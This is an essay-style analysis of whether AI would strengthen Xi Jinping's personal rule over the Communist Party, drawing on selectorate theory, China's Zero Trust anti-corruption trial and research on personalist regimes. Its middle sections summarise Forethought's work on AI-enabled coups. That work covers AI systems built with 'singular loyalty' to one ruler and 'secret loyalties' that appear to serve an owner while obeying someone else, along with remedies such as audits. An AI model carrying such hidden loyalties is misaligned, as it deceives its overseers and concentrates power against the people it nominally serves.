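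Most administration in China is local, and by Patel's figures provincial and local governments do about 85% of government spending. The centre controls a good deal of this spending without AI. It has collected the value-added tax since 1994 and later took over collecting nearly all other taxes, and it returns part of the money as conditional grants. But someone still has to inspect factories and settle land disputes. In the 2025 interview Patel expected AI to be able to do most white-collar work within about five years. If he is right, AI would probably take over permits and benefit claims first, and disputes in which villagers want to argue with a person last.

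There is better evidence on coercion. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and colleagues, 2023) combined data on Chinese government contracts for facial recognition with records of unrest since the early 2010s. Local unrest led governments to buy more of the technology, and the purchases reduced later unrest. This shows that AI makes the police more effective, but police officers still make the arrests. Von Knebel thinks drones will reduce governments' reliance on military personnel but are unlikely to replace them entirely in the near term.

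Production involves workers more than officials, but it affects how much a government needs either. In *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith study how leaders respond to a threat of revolution. Whether these leaders suppress freedoms or offer more public goods depends partly on where the government's revenue comes from. A government funded by oil needs its citizens' work much less than one funded by their taxes. AI companies and automated factories could one day reduce the Chinese government's need for its citizens' work in a similar way, but that would take far more automation than China has now.

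### Zero Trust

Most of these uses of AI help officials do their jobs, but China has also tried using AI to catch corrupt ones. Stephen Chen's February 2019 article in the South China Morning Post, *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off for being too efficient?*, described Zero Trust, a system that the Chinese Academy of Sciences had developed with the Party's internal control bodies.

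Zero Trust used more than 150 central and local government databases to map each official's relatives and friends. It looked for events such as a sudden rise in bank savings, a new car, or a bid for a government contract in the name of somebody close to the official. It then calculated the probability that the event involved corruption and alerted the authorities if it passed a set level. Chen reported that the system had caught 8,721 officials since 2012 for offences such as embezzlement and nepotism. Some went to prison, but most kept their jobs after a warning or a minor punishment.

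The number is hard to judge without knowing how many honest officials the system flagged, or how many corrupt ones ordinary investigators would have found in the same places. It is also small, since discipline bodies now punish about as many people every four days. The trial covered only 30 counties and cities, about 1% of China's administrative area, and most of them were poor and far from the centres of power.

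Several of the local governments, including Mayang county, Huaihua city and Li county in Hunan province, had already switched the system off. A researcher on the project suggested that officials there might not feel comfortable with the new technology. The system also could not explain how it had reached a conclusion, so investigators had to check its results. They needed access to databases that other departments guarded.

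Today's language models might help with the explanations, because they can read documents and write out the reasons for a suspicion. They would not change who controls the databases. In the Hunan trial, the officials being monitored, or their colleagues, could turn off the monitoring system. Xi could forbid that, but he would then rely on discipline inspectors to enforce the ban and decide which alerts to pursue. The inspectors would gain power over other officials, as General Zhang Shengmin did in the military purge. Monitoring cadres with AI would probably make a leader somewhat less dependent on local officials but more dependent on inspectors.

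### Censored data and the ruler's information problem

People who fear a ruler hide what they think, so the more he punishes dissent, the less he can learn about it. In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), a Foreign Affairs article, the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue that AI could make this worse. A machine-learning system finds patterns in its data, and in an autocracy the ruler's own policies have shaped much of that data.

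Suppose a leader believes that the people of one region are disloyal. Police watch the region more closely and record more offences there. An AI system trained on these records rates the region as more dangerous, and the police send more officers. The leader now has a number that seems to confirm his belief, and nobody below him will want to tell him that his belief produced it. Democracies make the same kind of mistake, but their newspapers, courts and elections give them more chances to notice it.

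There is direct evidence that censorship affects what a language system learns. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts (2021) trained word embeddings on Baidu Baike, which operates under Chinese censorship, and on Chinese-language Wikipedia, which doesn't. Word embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers calculated from the words that appear near it, so they capture which ideas a text links together. The two sets linked words such as "democracy" and "freedom", and figures and events from Chinese history, to quite different adjectives. These differences also affected the results when Yang and Roberts used the embeddings to classify news headlines as positive or negative.

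A leader who asked a system trained on censored text whether people liked his policy could therefore get his own propaganda back. To avoid this, his staff could train a private system on uncensored foreign text and on the confidential reports that Chinese agencies write for senior leaders. Some records are also much harder to censor than opinions. Zero Trust, for example, used records of bank balances and property transfers, which officials can disguise but can't easily avoid creating.

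AI will probably be better at detecting officials' hidden money than their hidden doubts. This seriously limits its use to Xi, because the officials most dangerous to him are those who profess loyalty and keep their plans out of any database. AI also cannot correct a figure if everyone who enters it has the same reason to lie. In Wuhan in early 2020, a system that searched hospital records would have detected the outbreak only if local officials had let the hospitals record it.

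### The price of loyalty

If AI did overcome these difficulties and a leader could manage with far fewer people, selectorate theory could be used to estimate how much freer he would be. In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) define the selectorate as the people with an institutional say in choosing leaders, and the winning coalition as the smallest group of them whose support the incumbent needs to stay in power. They call the sizes of these two groups S and W, respectively.

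In each round of the model, the leader has revenue R. She can spend it on public goods, which benefit everybody, or on private goods, which go only to her coalition, and she keeps the rest. A challenger then proposes his own coalition and offer. He takes over only if fewer than W members of her coalition support her and at least W members of his support him.

The challenger struggles to win supporters because they can't be sure he will keep them. Each member of the selectorate has some personal or ideological affinity with each politician, but nobody learns the challenger's affinities until he is in office. He then rebuilds his coalition from the people he has the most affinity with, so somebody who helped him win has only a W/S chance of staying in it. If the coalition is small and the selectorate large, defecting is risky, and the current leader's supporters stay loyal for modest rewards.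 Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call this the loyalty norm.

The size of the coalition also affects what the leader buys. In their example, $1,000 can pay for a public good worth $20 to each person or for private payments to supporters. Ten supporters would prefer the payments, at $100 each, but a hundred would get only $10 each and prefer the public good. This would suggest that a leader who needed far fewer supporters because of AI would govern less for the public. But Arena and Nicoletti show that the prediction about public goods depends on modelling choices that the theory's core assumptions don't justify.

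Lecture slides from the University of Chicago's *Institutions, Incentives, and Power* (2023) give a simplified version that makes the cost of loyalty easy to calculate. If everyone wants only private goods, a challenger would share all of R among W people, giving each R/W. Each person who supports him has a W/S chance of being included, so his offer is worth R/S on average. The leader must match that for each of her W supporters, at a total cost of R × W/S.

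Let R be 100 and S be 200, close to the number of full members of China's Central Committee. With a coalition of 20, the challenger offers each member 5, but a supporter of the leader has only a one in ten chance of getting it, so the offer is worth 0.5. The leader matches it by paying 20 people 0.5 each, or 10 in total. With a coalition of 5, the challenger offers 20 each, but the chance falls to one in forty. The offer is still worth 0.5, so the leader pays only 2.5 in total, and the whole saving comes from having fewer supporters.

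The full model gives the challenger a better opening bid. To win he needs at least one of the leader's own supporters now, and he can promise that person a certain share of the entire revenue in the first round. The risk of being dropped begins only in the second. If supporters care only about private goods and value them in proportion to their amount, and affinities are tiny, the equation in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' paper reduces to:

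cost = R(1 − δ) / (1 − δW/S)

Here δ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much a supporter values a reward in the next round relative to the same reward now. The table uses δ = 0.9.

| | Coalition of 20 | Coalition of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified model, total cost | 10 | 2.5 |
| Simplified model, cost per supporter | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Full model, total cost | 11.0 | 10.2 |
| Full model, cost per supporter | 0.55 | 2.05 |

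In the full model the leader saves about 7%, compared with 75% in the simplified one, and the saving stays below 8% whatever the value of δ. With only five people to win over, the challenger can offer each a windfall of 20 in the first round, so the leader has to pay each of them nearly four times as much. A leader who used AI to shrink his coalition might therefore save little money.

The theory is also hard to apply to China. The Chicago slides treat an autocracy's party members as its selectorate and the central committee as its winning coalition. With about 101 million Party members and 200 full Central Committee members, the ratio of coalition to selectorate (W/S) would be about two in a million, and in the simplified model the leader would need to spend almost nothing on loyalty. If the selectorate is the Central Committee itself, the amount depends on how many of its members the leader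 needs. The choice of definition changes the result far more than any plausible effect of AI. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, a critical review of the theory, doubts that its two main concepts are useful where formal rules for changing leaders don't exist or don't matter. That criticism applies to China, where the people who formally elect Xi hold jobs he appointed them to.

The model also gives every supporter equal weight, but a general who commands troops near Beijing can do a leader much more harm than a provincial Party secretary can. A leader like Xi would probably value AI more for reducing his need for people who could remove him than for saving him money.

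### Coalitions of the weak

Rulers had a way to reduce that danger long before AI. Shih's *Coalitions of the Weak* describes how Mao in his later years replaced experienced officials who had wide networks with men who were inexperienced or had a political stain on their record. According to UC San Diego, Shih came to the idea while gathering biographies of China's elite, when he noticed a group of generals who had avoided removal during the Cultural Revolution as thousands of others fell. The China Project reports that besides these generals, Mao promoted writers with little experience of government, whom Shih calls "scribblers".

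Choosing weak officials makes the members of the coalition less dangerous, but it does not shrink the coalition, because the leader still needs their work. An official with a bad record can't easily lead others, because a rival can bring the record up at any time. A newcomer has few friends in the army or the provinces and would probably lose his place if the leader fell. In selectorate theory's terms, a weak official is much less likely than his colleagues to join the next coalition, so he stays loyal for smaller rewards.

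Shih sees something similar under Xi. He told Patel that some decision-makers who have performed badly keep Xi's trust, perhaps because their weakness makes them dependent on him. His example is He Lifeng, the vice-premier for finance, whom Shih blames for a property bubble in Tianjin that left a district of empty office towers. One official is weak evidence of a general method, and Xi may value He for other reasons. Xi's treatment of the army fits the pattern less well. As a local official in Fujian in the late 1980s and early 1990s, Xi built a dormitory for officers and joined an anti-aircraft regiment, and he later promoted some of the men he knew there. Some of them have since fallen in his purges, even though they owed him their careers.

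Officials chosen for weakness are likely to give poor advice and run things badly, and Mao's weak allies could not protect his wife after his death.

AI might make it less risky for a leader to choose officials for their dependence on him rather than their ability. A mediocre minister with a very capable AI adviser could perhaps run a ministry tolerably well. Nobody has shown this in China, but it needs much less advanced technology than replacing the minister, and it could strengthen one-man rule even if people still held every Party office.

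### Singular loyalty

A more radical possibility is that AI means the leader no longer needs the minister. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They point out that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse orders. Their reluctance to do something illegal or cruel has often limited what rulers can do. In 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The leadership had to find other commanders who would, and enough obeyed for the crackdown to go ahead.

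If AI systems could do all of these jobs, their developers could build them to follow the instructions of one person. The report calls this singular loyalty and argues that it will probably not arise by default, because there will be pressure to make AI systems follow the law, especially in government and the army. It gives three reasons why this pressure might fail. Leaders will use their authority to demand obedient systems. Engineers will find it hard to specify when a system should refuse a leader, because laws, orders and ethics often conflict. And in a war or another emergency, governments may deploy systems before anybody has checked them properly.

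Once this happened, the leader could use the systems to replace the people who had helped him, including his closest allies. Forethought points out that he wouldn't need to automate the whole army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening. Even without robot soldiers, cheap AI labour would let a government use legal powers it now lacks the staff to use. A leader could then have a rival investigated for every minor offence.

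Forethought's report is mainly about people who seize power, and Xi already has it. AI loyal to him alone would mostly protect him from removal. It would be easier to introduce in China than in a democracy, at least in the armed forces. In one of the report's scenarios, engineers build military AI to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which takes priority. As chairman of the Central Military Commission, Xi can decide without a majority, so a military system that followed the Party's rules would obey him anyway. In civilian matters the rules require committees to vote, so a system that obeyed Xi alone would break them.

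Forethought's argument depends on several developments, and the evidence covers only the earliest.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| AI finds officials who may be corrupt | Shown in a small trial, which some local governments ended |
| AI helps police prevent unrest | Shown for facial recognition, with officers still in charge |
| AI does most of the desk work in government | Forecast |
| AI replaces enough soldiers to keep a leader in power | Forecast |
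| All these systems obey one person | Forecast, though rulers would have an obvious reason to want it |
| AI maintains and improves itself without engineers | Forecast, and the hardest for outsiders to check |

The report said in April 2025 that its scenarios needed AI far more capable than anything then available. AI has improved quickly since, but a government would also have to put the systems into its ministries and army, and the officials who would lose power would run much of that work. The resistance in Hunan to Zero Trust, a tool that only looked for corruption, suggests that they would do it slowly.

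### Engineers, operators and rivals

A leader who relied on AI instead of officials would still need people to run it. Engineers train the models, technicians keep the data centres working, and security staff hold the passwords. These people could become the new winning coalition, and they might be harder to control than the officials they replaced.

The simplified model shows why. Suppose the leader needs five engineers and only 20 people in the country could do the work. With those 20 as the selectorate, W/S is a quarter and keeping the engineers loyal costs 25, two and a half times what the leader paid 20 officials drawn from 200. An engineer who defects can expect the next leader to need him too, so threatening to replace him does little to keep him loyal. The engineers also cost more in the full model, but the gap is smaller, 12.9 against 11.0. China's travel bans on AI researchers suggest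 that the state already regards some of them as hard to replace.

Forethought answers that AI will eventually do the engineers' work too, including building better AI. A leader could then dismiss the engineers one by one. He would be in most danger before that, while he still needed them and they could see what he was building. He could reduce the danger by the old methods, choosing engineers who have no political following and having inspectors watch them.

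A leader also can't tell by looking whether an AI system obeys him. Forethought describes "secret loyalties", in which a developer builds a system that appears to serve its owner but follows somebody else's instructions. Its report says that such deception was basic and easy to discover in 2025, but it expects more advanced systems to hide it much better. A rival might also break into systems that nobody had tampered with. This would be easier if the army bought all its AI from one supplier, because a few flaws could then open most of its weapons to an attacker. The leader could lose much of the army through a compromised system, which would be worse than losing one province because its Party secretary changed sides.

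As remedies, Forethought recommends buying from several developers, having independent auditors check the systems, and requiring more than one senior person to approve military orders. Each would protect a leader against rivals but also give other people some power over him. Without these safeguards, one successful hacker or disloyal engineer might be able to take control of everything, but adopting them would make him depend on a new coalition. A leader as wary of his generals as Xi might well distrust both choices and keep more human soldiers than the technology required.

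The Party has its own reasons to prevent AI from being loyal to one person. Shih told Patel that it fears someone inside or outside the Party will use AI to usurp its power. Whether the people it puts in charge of stopping AI systems would restrain Xi depends on who appoints them. If his personal office chose them, they would mainly protect him against rivals. If Party committees chose them and could replace them, they might be able to stop a system that he wanted to keep running, though that would take great courage.

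Officials can uphold both Xi and the Central Committee, as the Two Upholds require, because they seldom have to choose between them. Engineers building an AI system to carry out a leader's orders would have to decide in advance what it should do if the Central Committee elected someone else. If the system kept obeying the old leader, he would no longer need the Committee. If it obeyed whoever was general secretary, the leader would still depend on the 200 or so people who can formally replace him.

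## Xi's goals and the Party's interests

Whether an AI system obeys Xi or whoever is general secretary matters for policy only if the two would give it different orders. One argument is that they would, because Xi has goals the Party doesn't share, he would pursue them even if doing so harmed the Party, and AI would make this possible. Each of these three claims could be false even if the other two are true.

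### What Xi says he wants

On 5 January 2013, seven weeks after becoming general secretary, Xi spoke to the new Central Committee. The official English text, *Issues Concerning Socialism with Chinese Characteristics* (2024), ends with his goal for China to be a modern socialist country that is "prosperous, strong, democratic, culturally advanced, and harmonious" by 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic. He calls the wider project the rejuvenation of the Chinese nation, or the China Dream. In 2017 he told the Party congress that China should largely modernise by 2035.

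Xi also wants to take Taiwan. Steve Tsang says in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Steve Tsang* that Xi intends to do this by 2050 at the latest, and by then to have an international order centred on China or at least friendly to it. The deadline is Tsang's interpretation of Xi's thought. Tsang also thinks Xi cares more about technological strength than about fast economic growth or ordinary people's living standards.

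In their reply to reviews of their book (Lampton, Brown and colleagues, *Steve Tsang and Olivia Cheung's The Political Thought of Xi Jinping*, 2024), Tsang and Cheung write that "what matters most to Xi is his hold on power", even ahead of the China Dream. Xi doesn't say this himself, so they infer it from his actions as well as his texts.

### What the Party needs

An organisation has no wishes of its own, so outsiders have to infer the Party's interests from what keeps it in power and what its members stand to lose. The Party's most basic interest is its monopoly of power. Shih told Patel that the leadership guards this monopoly even when the Party's survival is not at stake. He said it will reject a sensible policy that would give banks or scientists more independence, even if the result is slower growth or deaths. He was explaining why China kept its strict COVID-19 controls for so long,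 and he attributed this behaviour to the Party, not just to Xi.

Members also want predictable careers, protection from arbitrary punishment, and their pay. In Asia Society's *China 2026* (2025), Thomas and Tsering warn that local government debt could leave some officials unpaid. They estimate the hidden part of that debt at 90 to 110 trillion yuan ($12–15 trillion). But what benefits members can harm the Party, as when a corrupt mayor gains from lax discipline.

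| Aim | Xi | The Party |
|---|---|---|
| A modern, powerful China by 2049 | His main stated goal | Its goal before he took office |
| Taiwan | Wants it by 2050, in Tsang's reading | Has claimed it since 1949 |
| A monopoly of power | Needs it | Needs it |
| Self-reliance in technology | Among his highest priorities | Broad agreement |
| Orderly succession | Has prevented any planning for it | Benefits from it |
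| Secure careers for officials | Puts loyalty and discipline first | Members want them |

Xi's biggest goals are mostly the Party's too. Jiang Zemin had already set the 2049 target at the 1997 congress. Tsang and Cheung accept that Xi Thought partly reflects a consensus in the Party, particularly on keeping the regime secure, on nationalism centred on the Party, and on self-reliance. Xi's interests differ most clearly from the Party's over his own tenure. Tsang and Cheung think the orderly successions that Deng arranged made the regime more durable, and that Xi has weakened the regime by replacing them with his own rule.

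### Three policies that may have cost the Party

Xi's anti-corruption campaign has punished millions of officials and made many others afraid to act. Jessica Teets has surveyed local officials and found that their safest course is to wait for orders and then carry them out to excess. During an environmental campaign that began in 2016, some local officials closed whole industries, including firms that were investing in cleaner production. Businesses went bankrupt and laid off workers.

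Xi is evidently willing to let officials suffer for his policies. That doesn't mean he is acting against the Party, because corruption was weakening it and the anti-corruption campaign was popular. Teets reports that Tsang and Cheung also find that his changes reduced local corruption and made policy more uniform across the country. The Party has been harmed by losing information and initiative, but Xi may think the gains justify that loss.

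Welfare is a better test because Xi has explained his view. In *Make Solid Progress Towards Common Prosperity* (2023), the English text of an August 2021 speech on reducing inequality, he warned that excessive benefits would encourage "idlers" and said this would remain true when China had more money. Cost is therefore not his only objection, and new wealth from AI might not change his mind. Bloomberg's *Xi's AI Nightmare Is an Out-of-Control Welfare State* (2026) reports that he resisted cash payments to households during the pandemic because he feared setting a precedent that could backfire on the Party and himself.

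Yet the Party would probably gain from more generous welfare. According to Mint's *China's consumption revival may start with social safety net*, the International Monetary Fund estimated that doubling rural social spending could raise consumption by a cumulative 2.4 percentage points of GDP over five years. Welfare may also prevent unrest when machines replace workers. An opinion article in The Korea Times (2026) cites research by Avner Greif and Murat Iyigun, which found that English counties that spent more per head on poor relief had fewer riots during industrialisation.

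This danger now worries people who advise on China's AI policy. Sheehan asked influential members of that community to rank seven risks from AI, and in early 2024 they ranked its effect on jobs sixth. He reports in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that two years later they ranked it near the top. Youth unemployment was 16.9% in March 2026, according to Lawfare, though AI is only one possible cause.

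But the dispute over welfare isn't simply between Xi and the Party. Han Wenxiu, a senior economic official, also warned against "welfarism" in 2021, according to the South China Morning Post. He worked for the commission that had just heard Xi's speech, so his warning is weak evidence that he reached the same view independently.

In October 2026 the journal of the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, published a proposal to raise farmers' pensions and cut those of civil servants. Zheng Gongcheng, who co-wrote it, sits on the legislature's standing committee, as Jia and Zhu (2026) report in *China's Social Security System Fails to Narrow Inequality, Chinese Scholars Argue*. If Zheng is right, a fairer system would help the Party but cost its own officials money. A collective leadership that depended on those officials might find such a system harder to adopt than Xi would.

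The public is also divided, or at least suspicious. People who wanted better jobs and higher wages first complained online about a plan to expand pension and medical insurance coverage and make employers pay their share, according to AsiaOne's *China's push to bolster social insurance schemes draws online backlash* (2026).

Xi accepts some redistribution. Pei's *The Origins and Implications of Xi Jinping's "Common Prosperity" Agenda* (2021) says that Xi personally put common prosperity on the Party's agenda in 2020, and the 2021 speech promises higher basic pensions. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reports that the finance ministry budgeted 12.4 trillion yuan for education, health, social protection and similar purposes in 2026, up 5.4% on the year before, and that the families of more than 25 million children have received child-rearing allowances for 2026. Xinhua's *China's social security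 improvements to unleash consumer power* (2026) reports that since January the government has given disabled elderly people monthly vouchers towards the cost of care.

Xi seems to oppose broad entitlements but accept help for particular groups, especially when the state decides how the money is spent. Tsang calls Xi's commitment to redistribution "skin-deep". He and Cheung argue that Xi has enough control over the government to do much more if he wanted to. This is a fair point, although local governments already have heavy debts.

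Xi's preference for security over growth can look like a personal agenda. Thomas and Tsering describe Party control, national security and self-reliance as his personal priorities, and contrast them with growth and people's livelihoods. A 2024 revision of the State Secrets Law widened the range of information that counts as sensitive, and tough enforcement of the Counter-Espionage Law has made ordinary business riskier for foreign firms. Heavy investment in advanced industry can also leave less money for consumers.

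But Shih's account suggests that the Party would also accept slower growth to keep control under other leaders. Kerry Brown, another of the book's reviewers, traces the drive for self-reliance to China's dependence on foreign technology, a weakness any Chinese leader would have inherited. Xi probably shares Jiang and Hu's aim of keeping the Party in control but gives growth less weight, since they relied more on rising incomes to keep the public quiet. Thomas and Tsering expect even Xi to become more pragmatic when growth targets or social stability are in danger.

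These cases are good evidence that Xi will sacrifice officials' security, but much weaker evidence that his goals for China differ from his colleagues'.

### How AI could change what Xi has to concede

AI could help Xi follow his own preferences long before it could replace his officials. He now has to compromise when the economy weakens, as he did when he reassured the technology companies he had punished. Lampton argues that a Chinese leader can't maximise one-man power, economic dynamism and social stability at once.

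If AI produced innovation and tax revenue with fewer independent entrepreneurs and confident consumers, Xi could keep strict security rules and refuse broad welfare with less harm to growth. However, AI that put millions out of work would make welfare harder to refuse, because more people would need help from the state.

Tsang thinks regime security overrides every other consideration for Xi. This implies that Xi would pay for welfare if unemployment threatened his rule, even though he dislikes handouts. He and his colleagues would then differ less over welfare just when it mattered most. They could differ more again if AI made the police so effective that he could contain protests without paying for welfare. Facial recognition has already helped local governments prevent unrest, though nobody has shown that it could do so during mass unemployment.

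### The lesson Xi took from the Soviet collapse

People who doubt that Xi would turn AI against the Party can point to what he says about the Soviet Union. In the 2013 speech he said that the Soviet Communists fell partly because they repudiated Lenin, Stalin and their own history, which confused members about what they believed until Party organisations stopped working and the army no longer followed the Party. A month earlier he had told officials that the loss of ideals and beliefs was an important reason for the collapse, according to China Change's *Beijing Observation* (2013). Lampton writes that Xi also blames Mikhail Gorbachev's personal weakness. Palladium's *Xi Jinping in Translation* (2019) concludes that Xi thinks his Party can avoid collapse if its officials keep their faith.

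On this view, a general secretary who used AI to weaken the Party would repeat the Soviet mistake. Yan Bennett, another reviewer, writes that "Xi is nothing without the party". Alfred Chan's biography, which Perry reviews, says that Xi came to see Party control as essential to his own survival and the nation's. The Strategist's *From the bookshelf* describes his mission as making the Party "great again".

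Xi also has a reason to care what happens to the Party after his death. In the same speech he asked his audience to imagine that the Party had completely repudiated Mao, and said that neither the Party nor the socialist system would have survived. Only a Party still in power could protect Xi's reputation as it has protected Mao's. Even a strong leader can't count on his successors to do this, since Khrushchev denounced Stalin within three years of Stalin's death.

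But the Soviet lesson is selective, because it is about lost faith and weak leaders much more than leaders who are too strong. A Chinese essay translated by CSIS, an American think tank, finds the deepest lesson in problems within the Soviet party's leading group, which could include an overbearing leader as well as a weak one. Many of Xi's generation concluded from the Cultural Revolution that the Party had too much power. Shih thinks Xi, who suffered during it, learned a more personal lesson, that he must never be on the losing side.

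If Xi mainly values the Party as a tool, he would have less use for it once AI did the same work better. If he values it as his legacy, he needs people who will honour him after he dies, and AI is a poor substitute for them. Models trained to uphold Xi Thought could help protect his reputation, but his successors could retrain them.

### The same AI without Xi

A Party without Xi would probably still use AI to censor criticism, watch dissidents, strengthen the army and reduce China's dependence on foreign technology, because his colleagues share these aims. Bennett points out that Deng, Jiang and Hu never claimed to embrace American-style democracy either, and Deng sent the army against the protesters in 1989.

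Officials would probably notice the biggest change. Leaders who needed each other's support would have reason to protect their own followers from investigation, so they might limit AI monitoring by rank or require a committee to approve each case. This would make officials safer and perhaps more willing to experiment, but also make corruption easier to hide. Superiors might also support decisions like the one by officials in Hunan to switch off Zero Trust.

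Ordinary people might notice less difference between Xi and a collective leadership. The government already runs complaint hotlines and checks how quickly local officials respond, and either Xi or a collective leadership could use AI to extend that work. Field experiments cited by Lawfare found that local governments answered 36% of queries in China and 22% in the United States. A collective leadership might be more willing than Xi to spend money on consumers, but it could also protect civil servants' pensions at farmers' expense.

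The Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in Xinjiang, might have more at stake. Tsang links their forced assimilation to Xi's aim of creating one patriotic people. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review* says Tsang finds much dissatisfaction with Xi within the Party, and calls the Xinjiang policy counterproductive. New leaders might therefore use surveillance there less harshly. They would face little public pressure to do so if, as Tsang and Cheung think, most of the Han majority has accepted the Party's nationalism.

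### What Xi privately believes

Around 2008 Brown asked the director of a Marxism-Leninism department in Harbin whether he believed in Marxism-Leninism. The director froze, said "Well", and never finished the sentence. Outsiders have even less chance of getting Xi to say whether he believes in it.

Xi's texts are imperfect evidence of his beliefs. Wang Huning and his staff draft many of them, though Tsang and Cheung say that Xi approves every document issued in his name. Wang also helped to write the very different doctrines of Jiang and Hu, so we can learn little about Wang's own beliefs from his drafts. The official version of the 2013 speech contains only part of what Xi said. A leader would have published it whether he sincerely thought China needed the Party or only wanted the Party's obedience.

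Brown thinks that what Chinese leaders really believe is "neither here nor there", because their political fortunes depend on the ideas they profess. Those ideas are a sensible basis for predicting a leader who still needs his officials' belief and cooperation. They would be much less useful if AI freed him from that need, because he could then drop any he didn't believe.

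## Does one-man rule make reckless use of AI more likely?

Two leaders with the same goals may take very different risks to reach them. A decision is reckless if it accepts a large risk that a better-informed or more constrained decision-maker would refuse, regardless of how it turns out.

A sole ruler could be more reckless than a committee because nobody can veto his plans, his subordinates keep bad news from him, and he is unlikely to lose his job if he fails. Political scientists have tested this mainly by studying decisions about wars and nuclear weapons, because outsiders can count them.

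### Which dictators start fights

Jessica Weeks, an American political scientist, sorts dictatorships by whether other members of the regime can restrain the leader and whether civilians or soldiers dominate, according to *On Wisconsin* magazine. In a "machine", such as the Soviet Union under Khrushchev, influential party officials can restrain the leader. In a "junta", senior officers can. A "boss" is a civilian leader whom nobody in the regime can restrain, and a "strongman" is a military one.

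In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), Weeks compared how often each type of autocracy started a militarised dispute, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Bosses, strongmen and juntas all started more disputes than machines, which were no more belligerent than democracies. She argues that this is because party officials can remove a leader who blunders, as Khrushchev's colleagues did in 1964, and are more sceptical of force than military officers. A committee therefore restrains a leader only as far as its members dislike risk. China's Politburo is mostly civilian, so on this evidence it would probably favour caution if its members can speak up.

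The main challenge to Weeks's findings concerned military regimes. In *Are Military Regimes Really Belligerent?*, Kim (2016) pointed out that armies tend to take power in countries that face threats to their territory, and that such countries fight more regardless of who runs them. Once he controlled for territorial rivalries, the link between military rule and starting disputes disappeared. But civilian personalist regimes remained the most belligerent, and territorial threats did not make such regimes more likely to arise. Kim's criticism therefore weakens Weeks's claim about juntas much more than her claim about leaders like Mao.

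These results are harder to apply to Xi. Weeks's data end in 1999, and China under Xi has moved from one type towards another without a change of regime, so a measure that varies over time, like Wright's, would suit China better. China's wars are too few to help much. Mao sent troops to Korea in 1950 and against India in 1962, but China's last war, the 1979 invasion of Vietnam, came under Deng, who had to consider other veterans' views.

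Some of the same researchers applied the argument to Xi just after the 2017 congress. The Lowy Institute's *The move to one-man rule in China and beyond* (2017) predicted that he could become more willing to take risks to assert China's power, and that a leader with few constraints and many "yes men" would be more likely to miscalculate. It also warned that such leaders can change their minds on a whim, making policy erratic.

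### Which dictators seek the bomb

Most earlier research found that democracies and dictatorships were about equally likely to seek nuclear weapons. Way and Weeks (2014), in *Making It Personal*, argued that this comparison grouped very different dictatorships together, and found that personalist leaders were much more likely to pursue the bomb. An earlier draft, Way and Weeks (2012), gives the figures for 1946 to 2009. It scores regimes on eight questions much like the ten in the North Korea index. Mao counts as personalist on this measure, but Jiang Zemin does not.

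Scholars disagree about which countries had weapons programmes and when, so Way and Weeks ran their tests on two published lists of dates.

| | Singh and Way's list | Jo and Gartzke's list |
|---|---|---|
| Share of years personalist regimes spent seeking the bomb | 7% | 5.4% |
| Share for all other regimes | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| Odds for personalist regimes relative to others, after controls | 4.95 times | 6.11 times |
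| Programmes started | 17 | 15 |

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If an ordinary regime had a 2% chance of seeking the bomb in a given year, odds 4.95 times as high would give a similar personalist regime a chance of about 9%. The 4.95 estimate controls for factors including the number of neighbouring countries, military and industrial resources, and income per head. Way and Weeks left past conflicts out of their main models because personalist leaders tend to cause more of them, and controlling for a consequence of personalism would distort its measured effect. The result held when they added past conflicts as a check.

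These percentages also include years spent on programmes that failed. Libya's unsuccessful programme, which one list dates from 1970 to 2003, adds more than thirty personalist years. To avoid this, Way and Weeks also estimated the risk that a regime would start a programme in a given year. In their first model, this risk was 2.49 times as high for personalist regimes. If personalism made no difference, chance alone would produce gaps as large as those they found between 2% and 9% of the time, depending on the model.

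That is reasonable evidence, but it rests on few cases, and the two lists disagree about whether Egypt and Libya had weapons programmes. The pattern survived when Way and Weeks removed North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya one at a time. However, Bell (2016), in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, tested 31 variables that researchers had considered important, partly by checking whether they helped to predict cases left out of the calculation. Few explained much, and even fewer improved the predictions. Solingen, in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies?*, agreed with him about most of the statistical work. The size of the personalist effect is therefore much less certain than its direction.

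Way and Weeks's explanation of why personalist leaders want nuclear weapons matters more for AI. Such a leader can spend heavily without asking anyone, as North Korea did while many of its people starved in the 1990s. He can also blame sanctions on foreign enemies. Above all, he needs protection from foreign threats but fears his own generals, since an army strong enough to defend him could also overthrow him. Nuclear weapons reduce this problem because the scientists who build them command no troops.

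Xi has purged most of his high command, and the same distrust of his officers could attract him to military AI. Drones and automated planning would give him a stronger army with fewer officers who could turn against him. He would have a motive to deploy these systems before anyone had tested them well, and he has few experienced commanders left to object.

Braut-Hegghammer's *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons* says that personalist leaders are more likely to seek nuclear weapons but less likely to get them, and can become more dangerous if they succeed. Her two cases, Iraq and Libya, had weak states, whereas China has strong companies that develop AI without much help from Xi. *When personalism matters* (2024) studies countries that could make a bomb but haven't, and links this ability to starting conflicts mainly where the leader is a personalist. A partial advantage in AI might similarly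 embolden a leader whom nobody restrains.

### The Great Leap Forward

The Great Leap Forward is the strongest evidence from China that one-man rule is dangerous, because the leadership had stopped a smaller version of it two years earlier. In 1956 Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun thought investment was growing too fast and cut it back. Mao resented this, and in early 1958 he attacked both men for their caution, and they had to criticise themselves in front of the Party. When Mao then proposed much higher targets for steel and grain, nobody in the leadership opposed him. Deng Xiaoping admitted in 1980 that he, Liu Shaoqi and Zhou had not objected.

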